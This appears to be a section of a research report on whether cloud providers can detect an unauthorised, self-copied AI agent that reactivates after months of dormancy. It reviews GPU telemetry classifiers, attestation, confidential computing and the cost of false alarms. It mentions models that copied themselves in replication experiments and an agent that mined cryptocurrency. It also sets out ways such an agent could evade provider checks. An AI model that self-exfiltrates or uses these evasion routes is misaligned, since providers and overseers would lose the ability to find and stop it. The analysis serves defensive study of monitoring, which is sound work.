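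The studies also differ in what they count as inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded models reading batches of text in a continuous loop but never writing an answer, even though writing takes up most of a lone agent's GPU time. Their 97% result is therefore weak evidence of how the probe would classify an agent at work. Rahman and Tajdari included 264 inference runs with language models, some very large, but they list services with many simultaneous users as a gap. Their data may represent a program running alone better than the busy public services that a provider would want to rule out.

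Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more about the inference itself with WAVE, which uses detailed counters from NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for examining individual GPU calculations. Rahman and Tajdari write that WAVE separates families of inference with 87–93% accuracy. The code published with the study, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes a narrower task, checking whether a running model is as large as someone claims. The amount of calculation depends on the number and width of the model's layers, so the counters narrow down its possible size. In the tests, the software had to accept or reject claimed sizes that were 25% above or below the real one.

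This could help a provider if a model with 70 billion parameters appeared on a machine where the customer normally ran one with 8 billion. But according to Rahman and Tajdari, collecting WAVE's counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-minute task would take between 13 and 54 minutes. No customer would accept that all day, and an agent could easily notice even a short check. The model's size would also not identify its user.

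The table lists the distinctions that a provider might want to make, from the easiest to the hardest.

| Distinction | Closest evidence | What researchers have yet to test |
|---|---|---|
| Idle GPU or active GPU | Rahman and Tajdari recorded 34 idle runs, and Gargiulo and Kulp 10 idle traces | How well a classifier detects the restart itself, or a model that is loaded but waiting |
| AI or other work | Both classifiers can begin with this decision | The accuracy of this step on a provider's real mix of customers |
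| Training or inference | Accuracy of about 97–98% in both studies | Services with many users, and the current drawn while a model writes |
| Large model or small model | WAVE compares a model with its claimed size | A method fast enough for continuous use |
| An agent's inference or a customer's | None of these studies | The whole question |

The first two distinctions should apply reasonably well to a returning agent. A simple power threshold can separate a busy GPU from an idle one, so the classifier would be more useful for ruling out that a customer had started a video-rendering job or a physics simulation.

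### Detecting change without labelled examples

Nobody has confirmed a real case of a reactivated agent, so researchers have no labelled examples to give a classifier. Anomaly detection can work without labels. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) describes Unveil, an anomaly detection system that looks for hidden faults that slow AI work down, such as a GPU that receives too little power. Unveil runs on the provider's side and needs no access to the customer's programs, and monitoring added less than 2% to the running time.

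Unveil takes about 400 measurements per machine ten times a second, covering GPUs, processors, memory, disks and network connections. Every second, it compares the latest three seconds with everything it has recorded since monitoring began. It uses three statistical methods, which look for individual measurements far from their usual values, unusual combinations of measurements, and readings that are easy to separate from the rest. Unveil flags the moment if at least two methods agree. When Chen and colleagues limited a GPU's power while it served a 70-billion-parameter model, Unveil detected the fault within 34 seconds.

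A similar system could notice a GPU that suddenly became busy after six months idle, but only if it kept its record of the idle period. Unveil builds its initial baseline of normal activity from five overlapping windows, which takes about seven seconds. If monitoring began when the agent's server started, that baseline would consist of the agent's own activity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Unveil can miss a problem that is present from the start and remains stable.

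Keeping a long record is practical. Unveil produces about 6 GB of data per machine each day, or a little over 1 TB in six months. At four bytes per reading, Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters take up about 3 MB per GPU each day, or about 560 MB in six months. A provider could keep summaries for even longer.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues tested an older system, Prodigy, which learns from one healthy run of a program. When they ran the same program again without any fault, more than half of Prodigy's anomaly scores exceeded its alarm threshold. Ordinary variation between two runs of one program was enough to cause this, and customers' workloads vary far more.

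Unveil reduces the problem by comparing each flagged moment with a list of known faults. None of the flagged moments in healthy runs matched a listed fault, while 40% of those in runs with a deliberate fault matched the right one. Unveil logs unmatched moments for an engineer to examine and takes no automatic action. A provider looking for reactivated agents would have no such list, so its staff would have to investigate every unexplained change or ignore most of them.

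Security researchers have also used NVML counters to detect attacks as anomalies. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes recordings from an L40S in which idleness counts as normal. The anomalies are imitation cryptocurrency mining, repeated bulk copying of data out of the GPU, and Rowhammer, an attack that disturbs memory by repeatedly accessing the same parts of it. They do not include unauthorised inference. The imitation miner runs the same matrix multiplication as one of the normal training workloads but schedules it differently on the chip. An intruder who ran a model in the usual way might not differ from a normal customer even in scheduling.

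### How researchers could test for a returning agent

A direct experiment would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could install a harmless agent on a closed network, leave it idle, restart it, and give it ordinary tasks. They should also restart legitimate programs on identical machines after equally long pauses, including the programs that most resemble the agent, especially a chatbot with few visitors and a company's coding agent.

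Every program should run on the same selection of models, serving software and GPUs. If the agent always used Qwen and the chatbots always used Llama, a classifier could appear to recognise the agent when it had only learned to recognise the model. The researchers should also test the classifier on customers and agent programs that were absent from its training data, which is a stricter rule than keeping each run entirely in either the training or the test data.

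The experiment wouldn't have to take six months. An idle GPU should give much the same readings after an hour as after six months, and the researchers could write the longer pause into the simulated account records.

Researchers could first measure how reliably a classifier detects that a model has been loaded and has started answering requests. They could then test how well it distinguishes the agent from the lightly used chatbot, where the timing of requests might help. The hardest comparison would be between the unauthorised agent and a company's coding agent running the same model on similar work. A classifier given only GPU readings should score close to 50% there, and a much higher score would probably mean that the researchers had accidentally left a difference between the two sets of recordings.

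A second classifier could also receive account records, including who started the job, from which address, and whether the owner had created a new key beforehand. Its improvement over a classifier that uses only GPU readings would show how much the account records help a provider. The pauses would have to be equally long for agents and other jobs, or the classifier might learn to label any job with a long pause as an agent.

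The number of harmless restarts matters most for measuring false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless restart in 1,000, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 3,000 restarts would be:

0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 5%

If 3,000 harmless restarts produced no false alarms, that would be reasonable evidence that the true false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, at least for programs like those in the test. Rahman and Tajdari's 34 idle recordings are far too few, and they contain no restarts. At ten minutes each, 3,000 restarts on one H100 would take 500 hours. In the replication experiments, a pair of H100s rented for $5 to $8 an hour, so the GPU time would cost roughly $1,250 to $2,000.

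A laboratory can't reproduce the full variety of a provider's customers, however. The provider would also have to run the detector on real accounts and investigate a sample of the alarms with its customers' help.

### Work split across several providers

An agent could also divide its activity among several companies, so that each sees only a small part. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) analyses the same problem for the training of very large models. "Compute structuring" means splitting a job into pieces to stay below a legal reporting limit, much as a money launderer splits a large payment into small deposits. The paper discusses what providers could detect but includes no experiment.

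They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the training of a leading model, and that these companies verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Their method first compares each job with three thresholds: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the speed of data transfer between servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training.

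The method then adds up jobs that could belong together, either because one customer runs them one after another or because they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the total is too high, an inspector examines the customer. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms at this stage because they expect only a few companies to be large enough to attract attention.

An agent would fall far below these thresholds. For a legal limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Seferis and Fist suggest examining individual jobs from 10<sup>24</sup>. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so even at full speed it would need:

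10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 32 years

The threshold for operations per second would not help either. Seferis and Fist want it low enough that training a leading model below it would take at least three or four years. If training takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a four-year minimum puts the threshold at about 800 H100s running at full speed.

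Lowering the thresholds would cover a huge number of ordinary customers and still might not link the copies of an agent to one another. Seferis and Fist admit that their method fails if the parts of a job exchange almost no data. They consider this unlikely in the training of leading models, because the parts have to share updates to the weights. But when copies of an agent run inference, each already has the complete weights and can work independently. If they cooperate, they may only need to exchange short text messages.

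The proposal's identity checks could be more useful than its thresholds. Several providers comparing records might find that the same payment card had paid for a group of accounts that became active in the same week. Stolen accounts would defeat this check, because each has a different real owner. Many more companies rent out single GPUs than can host the training of a leading model, so it would also be harder to get all of them to take part.

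Sharing records would matter most for an agent that keeps a small program on one company's server and calls a model hosted by another. The companies could link the server to the model account by finding the server's network address in the account's request records. Seferis and Fist's reporting scheme would not reveal that link, because it covers only large workloads and the agent's server might not have a GPU.

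## Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs: proving what code runs

GPU readings can suggest that someone is running a model, but they don't identify the software. Attestation might identify it. The hardware signs a statement about the software or firmware it has loaded, and a remote party can check that statement. In principle, a provider could approve software before it runs instead of having to pick out a returning agent among thousands of similar customers.

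NVIDIA's attestation system is already in commercial use, but its main purpose is to protect customers from the companies whose machines they rent. Before sending patient records to a rented GPU, a hospital might want proof that the GPU is genuine and that the provider's staff can't read its memory. So the customer usually does the checking. A provider looking for an agent would instead have to demand proof from its customers.

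### From the key in the chip to the decision

The proof depends on a private signing key inside each GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses this key into the chip at the factory and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. A certificate from NVIDIA lets anyone check a signature made with the key.

When the GPU starts, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The GPU also takes measurements of what it has loaded. These are digests, short fingerprints calculated from the software's contents, and changing a single bit of the software gives a completely different digest. Alibaba Cloud, which offers protected GPU machines, says the GPU's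 report covers the hardware, its start-up firmware (the VBIOS) and its status.

NVIDIA also publishes reference measurements for each version of its driver, the program through which an operating system controls the GPU. Exactly what these cover is not obvious even to people who work with them. One user of NVIDIA's developer forum opened a discussion titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

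Whoever wants the proof then sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once. The GPU has to include it in the report, so nobody can reuse an old report from when the machine was still running approved software. In one version the nonce is 32 bytes long, which allows 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, too many for anyone to prepare a report for each in advance.

The GPU signs the nonce and the measurements with its private key, and the driver passes the signed report to a verifier, such as NVIDIA's online service. The service checks that the certificate is valid and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it, that the signature and nonce are correct, and that the measurements match the published reference values. A wiki page of the IETF, which sets internet standards, gives examples of these values for GPU drivers and for the firmware of GPUs, network cards and switches.

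The service records the result in a signed token, which other programs can check. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the token's fields, which include the GPU's model and unique identity, the versions of its driver and VBIOS, whether debugging is disabled, and whether the measurements matched. The token has no field for the application, the AI model's weights or the customer's reason for running them.

Someone still has to act on the attestation result, for instance by sending the machine the key to an encrypted model. In confidential computing mode, the GPU also accepts no work until it is marked as ready. NVIDIA notes that this doesn't happen automatically after attestation and leaves it to the user or the software that manages the machines. Google Cloud's instructions have the user enter a command for this after each reboot. A GPU's ready status therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked its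 attestation report.

The timing of attestation is a serious weakness against a dormant agent. NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at start-up. If the agent's machine was off during the pause, turning it on should prompt a new check. But if the machine stayed on, the old approval still applies, and the agent can start using the GPU without another check. NVIDIA advises customers to keep the driver's state in place even when nobody is using the GPU, because the protected connection depends on keys that would otherwise be lost. A provider could demand a new report every hour, but an unchanged machine would produce the same measurements each time.

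When a check goes through the online service, NVIDIA also collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity, and keeps them for as long as it needs them to run and secure the service. A new request after six months without any could indicate that a protected machine had started again. But the identity belongs to the GPU, which the provider may have rented to someone else in the meantime.

### Joining the virtual machine's proof to the GPU's

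A genuine GPU runs whatever work the computer sends it, so a provider also needs evidence about the computer. Recent Intel and AMD processors can run a confidential virtual machine, a customer's system whose memory the processor keeps encrypted. The processor signs its own report on the software the virtual machine started with. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes NVIDIA's contribution as extending the trust boundary from the processor to the GPU, so a program can use both within one protected area.

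Intel (2026) warns that a GPU alone isn't a complete protected environment. The virtual machine manages the data going to the GPU, and the two exchange keys to set up an encrypted channel. Intel therefore recommends composite attestation, in which a program collects evidence from the processor and the GPU separately and sends both sets to Intel. Intel checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and includes NVIDIA's answer in its own signed token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

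This makes the check depend on both Intel and NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes, and if the service is down, Intel issues no token. A provider that treated every missing token as suspicious would flag innocent customers whenever NVIDIA had an outage.

The virtual machine's measurements can identify the software image it started from, a ready-made copy of the operating system and programs. One design in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses an image with a minimal Ubuntu system and an inference server, with remote login disabled. Software from the security company Fortanix checks the machine's attestation and releases the model's key only under an approved policy. A related design in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires someone to register the image's digest before the system releases any production keys.

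### A provider that permits only approved images

Suppose a provider registers the digests of 20 images, permits GPU use only for those, and shuts down any machine that doesn't deliver a valid composite token within five minutes of starting. This policy would rely on reports and tokens that Intel and NVIDIA already issue. The shutdown is essential because, in NVIDIA's designs, a machine that fails the check doesn't get the model's key, which protects the model but wouldn't stop an agent that had brought its own weights.

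A dormant agent now restarts from an image it stored six months ago, which contains its own program, serving software and weights. The image's digest isn't on the approved list, so the provider shuts the machine down and records the account, the time and the digest. The provider can do this without knowing anything about the agent, which is an advantage over using a classifier.

Five minutes is still a long time for a model. The 4-bit, 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example could write at most 96 tokens per second on one H100:

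96 × 300 = 28,800 tokens

An agent could do some harm with that many, so the provider would be wise to keep the machine off the network until the token arrives.

The provider also couldn't tell from the record of a failed check that it had stopped an agent. If each of the 20 images gets a monthly update, the list gains 240 digests a year, and somebody has to remove the old ones. A researcher who returned to an old project and started last year's image would then fail the check just as the agent would.

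The image digest would not reveal an agent that starts from an approved image. The list of approved images would almost certainly include a general-purpose inference server, because many customers want one. Such an image contains a serving program such as vLLM but no particular model. The customer loads the weights after the machine has started, so the processor's measurement of the image does not cover them. An agent's machine and a machine running a company's chatbot would therefore deliver attestation tokens with the same image digest. The agent's own program needs no GPU, so it could run on a cheap server elsewhere and send its requests over the network. If the agent took over a customer's inference server that was already running, the machine would not restart or produce a new token.

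An agent that uses a hosted model doesn't start a GPU machine. The model company's servers load the same firmware and software whether or not an agent is among the callers, so their measurements wouldn't change when the agent restarts. The company would have to rely on its request records, as it does with stolen keys.

### Firmware, image, weights and purpose

NVIDIA describes attestation in general as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The phrase "operating as intended" is easy to misread, since NVIDIA's more specific claim for a GPU is that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The table separates four things a provider might want a customer to prove.

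| Subject of the proof | Method | Available now | Use against a reactivated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Compare the GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference values | Yes | Very little, since an agent can use a genuine GPU with current firmware |
| Software image | Compare the virtual machine's report with a registered digest | Yes, on confidential machines | Can exclude an unapproved image, but can't distinguish two users of an approved one |
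| Model weights | Have the approved image check the weights' digest before loading them | Not part of NVIDIA's GPU token; an image's builder could add it | Can exclude other models, but not an agent that uses an approved model |
| Purpose | None known | No | None |

Weights need their own check because a general-purpose server treats them as data. The builder of an image could add a small program that calculates the weights' digest and refuses to load them if the digest is unexpected. The virtual machine's report would then cover this program and indirectly prove which weights the server could load. Releasing the key to an encrypted model is weaker evidence because it shows that a machine could load that model, but not that it ran nothing else.

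A list of permitted weights would work much better than a list of forbidden ones. An agent could easily get around a list of forbidden weights, because slightly changing one parameter in a 70-billion-parameter model gives a new digest and has almost no effect on what the model can do. Such a change wouldn't get the agent onto a list of permitted weights, but its model might already be on the list. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that copied themselves in the replication experiments, is a public model that ordinary customers might well ask a provider to approve.

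An agent's purpose is harder to verify because it isn't a property of any file the hardware measures. A company's coding agent and an unauthorised agent can run on the same firmware, image and weights. They differ in their instructions and who gave them, and the instructions usually arrive after start-up. Even if an image contained fixed instructions, a digest would prove only that the text was unchanged, and somebody would still have to read it and decide whether the work was acceptable.

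### When the provider can't read the memory

Confidential computing lets a provider check a customer's image but prevents it from looking inside the machine afterwards. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes the technology as separating three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

Google's Virtual Machine Threat Detection does the kind of inspection that this rules out. According to Google Cloud, the service is part of the hypervisor and reads a running virtual machine's memory from outside, without pausing the machine or installing anything on it. Even an agent with administrator rights inside the machine would therefore find it hard to interfere with the scanner. The service scans each machine immediately after it is created and every 30 minutes after that, looking for known cryptocurrency-mining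 software and for tampering with the core of the operating system. At least once a day, it also copies the machine's disk and searches the copy for known malware.

VM Threat Detection can't scan confidential virtual machines, because their memory is encrypted. When Google introduced the service, it also promised in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* that the service would never process memory from these machines. The service also can't scan disks encrypted with keys that customers supply or manage, or machines with Arm-based processors.

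For a reactivated agent, this loss may be smaller than it seems, because none of the service's listed alerts concerns AI agents or unauthorised models. An agent that ran vLLM and a public model would have the same programs in memory as many legitimate customers. The scanner could catch an agent that mined cryptocurrency, as ROME did on Alibaba Cloud. If the mining ran continuously and the software was already known, the next scan should find it within 30 minutes. If the agent mined for only ten minutes at a random time, the chance of a scan during that time would be about one in three (10 ÷ 30), or zero on a confidential machine.

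An ordinary machine's memory may also hold the agent's instructions and the text it has written, which would be the best evidence of its purpose. Google says the service analyses only what it needs to detect threats, and customers would probably object to a provider that read their prompts. Encrypting the memory adds a technical barrier to reading this text, which is otherwise limited only by policy.

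Confidential computing can also prevent the provider from taking some of its GPU readings. In NVIDIA's container design, the GPU driver is installed only inside the protected virtual machine, so the provider can't read the NVML counters from the host in the usual way. It still has its billing records, control-plane logs and network volumes, and it can measure power from outside the machine.

Confidential computing slows GPUs only slightly. In NVIDIA's tests of Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on B300 GPUs, it reduced tokens per second by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number and length of the requests. At the lightest load, four requests at once, the loss was 2.0% or 3.5%, depending on their length. NVIDIA didn't report a test with one request at a time, which would be the closest match to a lone agent. An agent could easily accept losses of this size, but so could a bank or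 a hospital, so a provider would have no reason to suspect a machine just because it uses confidential computing.

A provider and its customers could compromise by putting a monitoring program inside the approved image. Attestation would prove that the machine had started with the monitor, which could check the model's requests and warn the provider without sending their text. Customers would have to trust the monitor not to leak anything else. The monitor would also have to keep working if an agent gained administrator rights after start-up, and the original attestation report couldn't establish that it would.

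### Physical attacks and the vendors' replies

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection of current Intel and AMD confidential virtual machines and, through them, NVIDIA's GPU attestation (SecurityWeek). AMD said it has no plans to provide mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its technology. Intel (2025) took the same position and said the research did not change its earlier statement on such attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice. It added that the researchers recommended software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive.

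An agent on a rented GPU has no physical access to the server, so it would need a human accomplice to benefit from these attacks. A provider that owns and guards its machines can reasonably rely on the attestation reports for its own purposes. The attacks are a bigger problem for outsiders who don't trust the owner, such as a regulator that wants proof of what a data centre has been running.

### Signed telemetry and hardware guarantees

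*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how signed telemetry, which Rahman and Tajdari proposed for operators who can't be trusted, could work. A meter in the chip, ideally inside a protected area, would count clock cycles or some other indicator of activity. The chip would sign the total with its own private key, and a verifier who already held the matching public key could confirm that the total came from that chip. The paper, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop, treats the method as a proposal with open questions, including which measurements to use and how to keep them reliable when someone tries to manipulate them.

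Signed totals could help a provider detect a dormant agent on a GPU reserved for one customer. If the GPU's signed count of work stayed the same from January to June and then rose quickly, the provider would have evidence of the idle period that an intruder couldn't have edited, even if the provider had deleted its detailed logs. On a GPU that passes from one customer to the next, the count would combine their work and reveal much less.

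A signature makes a reading more trustworthy, but a company's coding agent and an unauthorised one could still produce the same readings with equally valid signatures. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that need a licence to operate, where the licence would expire after a certain amount of computation. Six months of inactivity would not use up any of that allowance, so a dormant agent with access to a licensed chip could continue where it stopped.

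*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could read all data and instructions passing in either direction, sign statements about them without revealing the details, and optionally block work that broke a rule. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the signing key.

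The guarantee processor could also require regular firmware updates, for example every three months, and block the AI chip if one was missing. A stolen chip that had sat unused for six months would then be locked when an agent tried to start it. But a cloud company would keep its chips up to date, so the rule wouldn't affect an agent that returned to a rented one.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but they list unsolved technical problems and expect that early versions may have to compromise on security. In April 2025, they noted that confidential computing, a related technology, did not yet support work spread across several GPUs. NVIDIA now lists support for up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 systems.

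In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) place such devices in a larger scheme for governments that want to check each other's AI activities. The scheme has six layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They write that some versions of the built-in security features are already common, but they expect that the chip features, taps and sensors can still be circumvented until the research and infrastructure advance substantially.

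| Technology | Status |
|---|---|
| GPU signing key, secure start-up and signed GPU report | In use on recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs |
| Combined token for a virtual machine and its GPUs | Offered by Intel |
| Release of model keys only to a registered image | Specified in NVIDIA's reference designs, using existing software |
| Signed count of a GPU's work | Proposed by O'Gara and colleagues |
| Network taps and outside sensors for checking declared work | Proposed by Baker and colleagues; some suitable devices may already exist |
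| Guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Designed in outline by Petrie and colleagues |

The proposals in the lower half of the table also have a different target. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that their devices could govern only the most advanced AI. For small-scale uses, they suggest a minimal rule limiting how many chips can work together, which an agent on one or two GPUs would satisfy.

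## Ordinary idle accounts that wake up, and the cost of false alarms

An alarm designed to detect dormant agents that restart will also go off when ordinary customers return. How often this happens depends on how many legitimate accounts go idle and then start again. The best public evidence on this comes from studies of real cloud workloads.

### How often ordinary software stops and restarts

Microsoft's Azure Functions runs small pieces of a customer's code when something triggers them, such as a web request or a timer, and charges only for the time they run. *Serverless in the Wild* (Shahrad, Fonseca and colleagues, 2020) studied every run on the service from 15 to 28 July 2019. Customers group their code into apps, and 45% of the apps ran once an hour or less on average. About 3.5% ran only once in the first week. The busiest 18.6% accounted for 99.6% of all runs.

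The researchers also simulated a rule that unloads an app from memory after ten minutes without a run. For a quarter of the apps, at least half of the runs would have needed a fresh start. With a one-hour limit, a quarter of the apps would still have needed a fresh start for at least 25% of their runs. Restarts after a short silence are therefore far too common to be worth an alert.

Many of the apps ran at uneven intervals, so a provider may not be able to dismiss their restarts as scheduled. About 29% of the apps had at least one timer. Among apps that used only timers, only about half ran at perfectly even intervals, partly because one app can have several timers with different periods. For 40% of all apps, the standard deviation of the gaps between runs was larger than the mean.

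Shahrad and colleagues also built a forecaster that learns the usual gaps between each app's runs and loads the app shortly before its next expected run. Microsoft has put it into production, so a large provider can evidently maintain a separate baseline for every app. But the forecaster learns mostly from gaps of minutes or hours. A job that runs once a year produces only one gap a year, so a provider would need many years of records to learn its schedule.

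The study is limited as evidence about dormant agents because two weeks of data can't contain a six-month pause and the apps ran on CPUs rather than GPUs.

Newer records of AI models show the same pattern of short bursts of use and long idle periods. *C2CServe* (2026) analyses a three-week record of 89 models at Alibaba. The median active model was idle in 96% of the hours, so it was used in only about 20 hours over the three weeks. When a request arrives for an inactive model, the system has to reload the weights and prepare the GPU. An agent that restarted from stored weights would go through the same steps.

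Models that stay loaded also spend much of their time waiting. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), companies' model-serving workloads spent between 14% and 76% of their time with the GPU ready but doing nothing, and the gaps between requests often lasted several seconds. An agent waiting for a tool to finish could easily leave gaps that long.

Restarts may become even more common because idle GPUs are expensive. *ModelLess* (2026) presents a system that shuts down an idle model service within seconds and lends its GPUs to less urgent work. On the platform it studies, only 8% of the idle capacity would be usable if a model took minutes to restart, so providers have a strong reason to make the switch faster. If such systems spread, GPU memory will empty and refill many times a day, and a sudden refill will be weaker evidence of a dormant agent restarting than it is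 now.

No cloud company appears to publish the equivalent figures for whole accounts: how many go six months without activity, how many of those return each month, and how many return to use AI. Arrakis Security's figures for company agents include how many are idle, but not how many restart.

### Harmless reasons for a restart

Some work has a long cycle. A company may update its sales forecast every quarter or rerun a large simulation once a year.

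Activity on university accounts follows the teaching calendar. If a machine-learning course runs only in autumn, its account is idle for eight or nine months, and then 200 students load the same open-weight model in one week. If the provider checks this burst only against recent months, it looks as though someone has taken over the account. The burst would look normal next to the previous autumn's activity, provided that the university offered the course then and the provider kept the records.

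A disaster-recovery test can look more suspicious. Perhaps twice a year, a company starts standby copies of its systems somewhere else to check that it could survive the loss of its main data centre. The provider sees a long-idle account create many servers at once, read large files from storage and open connections it hasn't used for months. A real disaster would produce the same records, and an automatic block would then interrupt the company's recovery.

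Product launches are harder to predict from past records because they happen only once. A small company might test a chatbot in spring, leave it idle while raising money, and open it to the public in winter with the old keys. Traffic could then rise from nothing to thousands of requests an hour. Accounts also change hands. A new employee who takes over an abandoned project will probably create a new key, sign in from a new address and install newer software, all of which an intruder might also do.

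Customers could announce launches and recovery tests in advance to the provider, which could then ignore the expected activity. This would reduce false alarms from planned events at well-organised companies, but an agent that controlled an account could easily announce a false event to hide its own restart.

### A worked example with 20,000 restarts

The formula for precision shows how much these harmless restarts matter. Suppose 20,000 dormant accounts at one provider start again in a month, and one of them holds an agent. The provider's alarm checks each restart once, detects a returning agent 99% of the time and wrongly flags 3.06% of harmless restarts. The 3.06% is the rate at which Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other GPU work for training, and the other figures are invented. Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate for detecting returning agents.

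false alarms = 19,999 × 0.0306 ≈ 612

precision = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 612) ≈ 0.16%

So about one alert in 620 would be correct. The alarm would almost certainly flag the agent, but staff would have to find it among more than 600 innocent customers. If an agent returned once a year instead of once a month, staff would work through more than 7,300 false alarms for each real case, and they would be unlikely to examine the last few hundred as carefully as the first.

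For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one harmless restart in 20,000. By the same reasoning as in the proposed laboratory test, a provider would need to observe about 60,000 harmless restarts without a false alarm to be reasonably confident of that rate. In this example, that would take three months of all its restarts.

A more practical remedy is to combine the alarm with other evidence, as FortiGuard advises for stolen accounts. Suppose the provider also checks whether the restart came from a network address that the account had never used. The address would be new in 1% of harmless restarts, or about 200 accounts, and in 99% of restarts by agents. The provider would investigate only accounts that set off the alarm and restarted from a new address.

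If the two tests are independent, meaning that a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on the other no more likely, only 1% of the 612 wrongly flagged accounts also have a new address:

612 × 0.01 ≈ 6

precision = (0.99 × 0.99) ÷ (0.99 × 0.99 + 6.12) ≈ 14%

About one alert in seven would now be correct, which is good enough for a small team to take every alert seriously. But the tests are unlikely to be independent. An employee who inherits an old project runs unfamiliar software from an unfamiliar address, so one harmless event would trigger both. If half of the 200 accounts with a new address also triggered the GPU alarm, 100 false alarms would remain and only about 1% of alerts would be correct.

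The table adds the cost in staff time, assuming that each alert takes half an hour to investigate.

| Accounts that the provider investigates | False alarms a month | Precision | Staff hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those flagged by the GPU alarm | 612 | 0.16% | About 306 |
| Those that fail both tests, if the tests are independent | 6 | 14% | About 4 |
| The same, if half of the new-address accounts also trigger the GPU alarm | 100 | 1% | About 50 |
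| The same, if all of them do | 200 | 0.5% | About 100 |

The address test can also miss returning agents, which the table doesn't account for. An agent that restarts on the company server where it was stored would use a familiar address, so the test wouldn't flag it. If the address test caught only half of returning agents, precision would be about 7.5% even with independent tests.

Two people working 160 hours a month each could cover the 306 hours, and a large cloud company could easily afford them. Half an hour per alert may be too little, though, because the investigator often has to find someone who remembers what the account was for. At four hours per alert, the GPU alarm alone would take about 2,450 hours a month, or 15 people. The largest providers could afford even that if they thought the risk was serious. The harder problem is the effect on the 612 customers if the provider acts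 before investigating.

### When a provider suspends the wrong customer

On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's automated systems suspended the production account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Railway runs partly on Google Cloud and spends about $2 million a month there, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again*. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the suspension stopped its servers and databases on Google Cloud. Railway's own machines and those it had at Amazon kept running, but customers lost access to them once stored routing information expired, because the system that supplied the routes was on Google Cloud.

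Google restored access to the account at 22:29 UTC, within about 20 minutes of the first failures, but the outage lasted roughly eight hours. Disks, servers and networking each had to recover separately. The last disks were ready at 23:54, and network traffic resumed at 01:38. At 02:47, GitHub began limiting Railway's requests because so many arrived at once, which blocked some logins. Customers could deploy software again from about 04:00. According to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026), the outage affected all deployments and databases of the platform's 3 million users.

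The two companies' versions conflict on whether Google gave a warning. Khanduri and De Arkland write that the suspension was incorrect, that it was part of an automated action against many accounts, and that Google contacted no individual customers beforehand. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had found a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had already warned the affected users. Neither explains what in Railway's activity, if anything, looked like mining. Such alarms are hard to apply to a company that runs other people's code, because one customer's misuse can appear under the company's name.

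Railway's account was busy, so its losses were much greater than those of a typical dormant account, which few people depend on from day to day. A case from November 2026 is closer to a false alarm about reactivation. Infobae's *Google ampliará la verificación por mensajes SMS para reducir las suspensiones* (2026) reports that a developer named Noah reactivated a Google account he had not used for some time, to claim a free trial. Google's system classified the account as automated and blocked it.

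Noah had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. According to Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, Google suspended his account while he was attempting the identity check required to use the tool's models. Google later called the suspension a mistake by the systems that look for hijacked accounts and said it had nothing to do with AI use. It restored the account within a day. By then, millions of people had seen Noah's complaint and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised to fix the problem, whereas customers without that kind of audience have to rely on the appeal form.

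This was a personal account, and it isn't known how long it had been idle or which signals led to the block. But an automated system mistook a person for a bot when he returned to an unused account to try an AI product. A provider trying to detect returning agents would look for much the same sequence of events.

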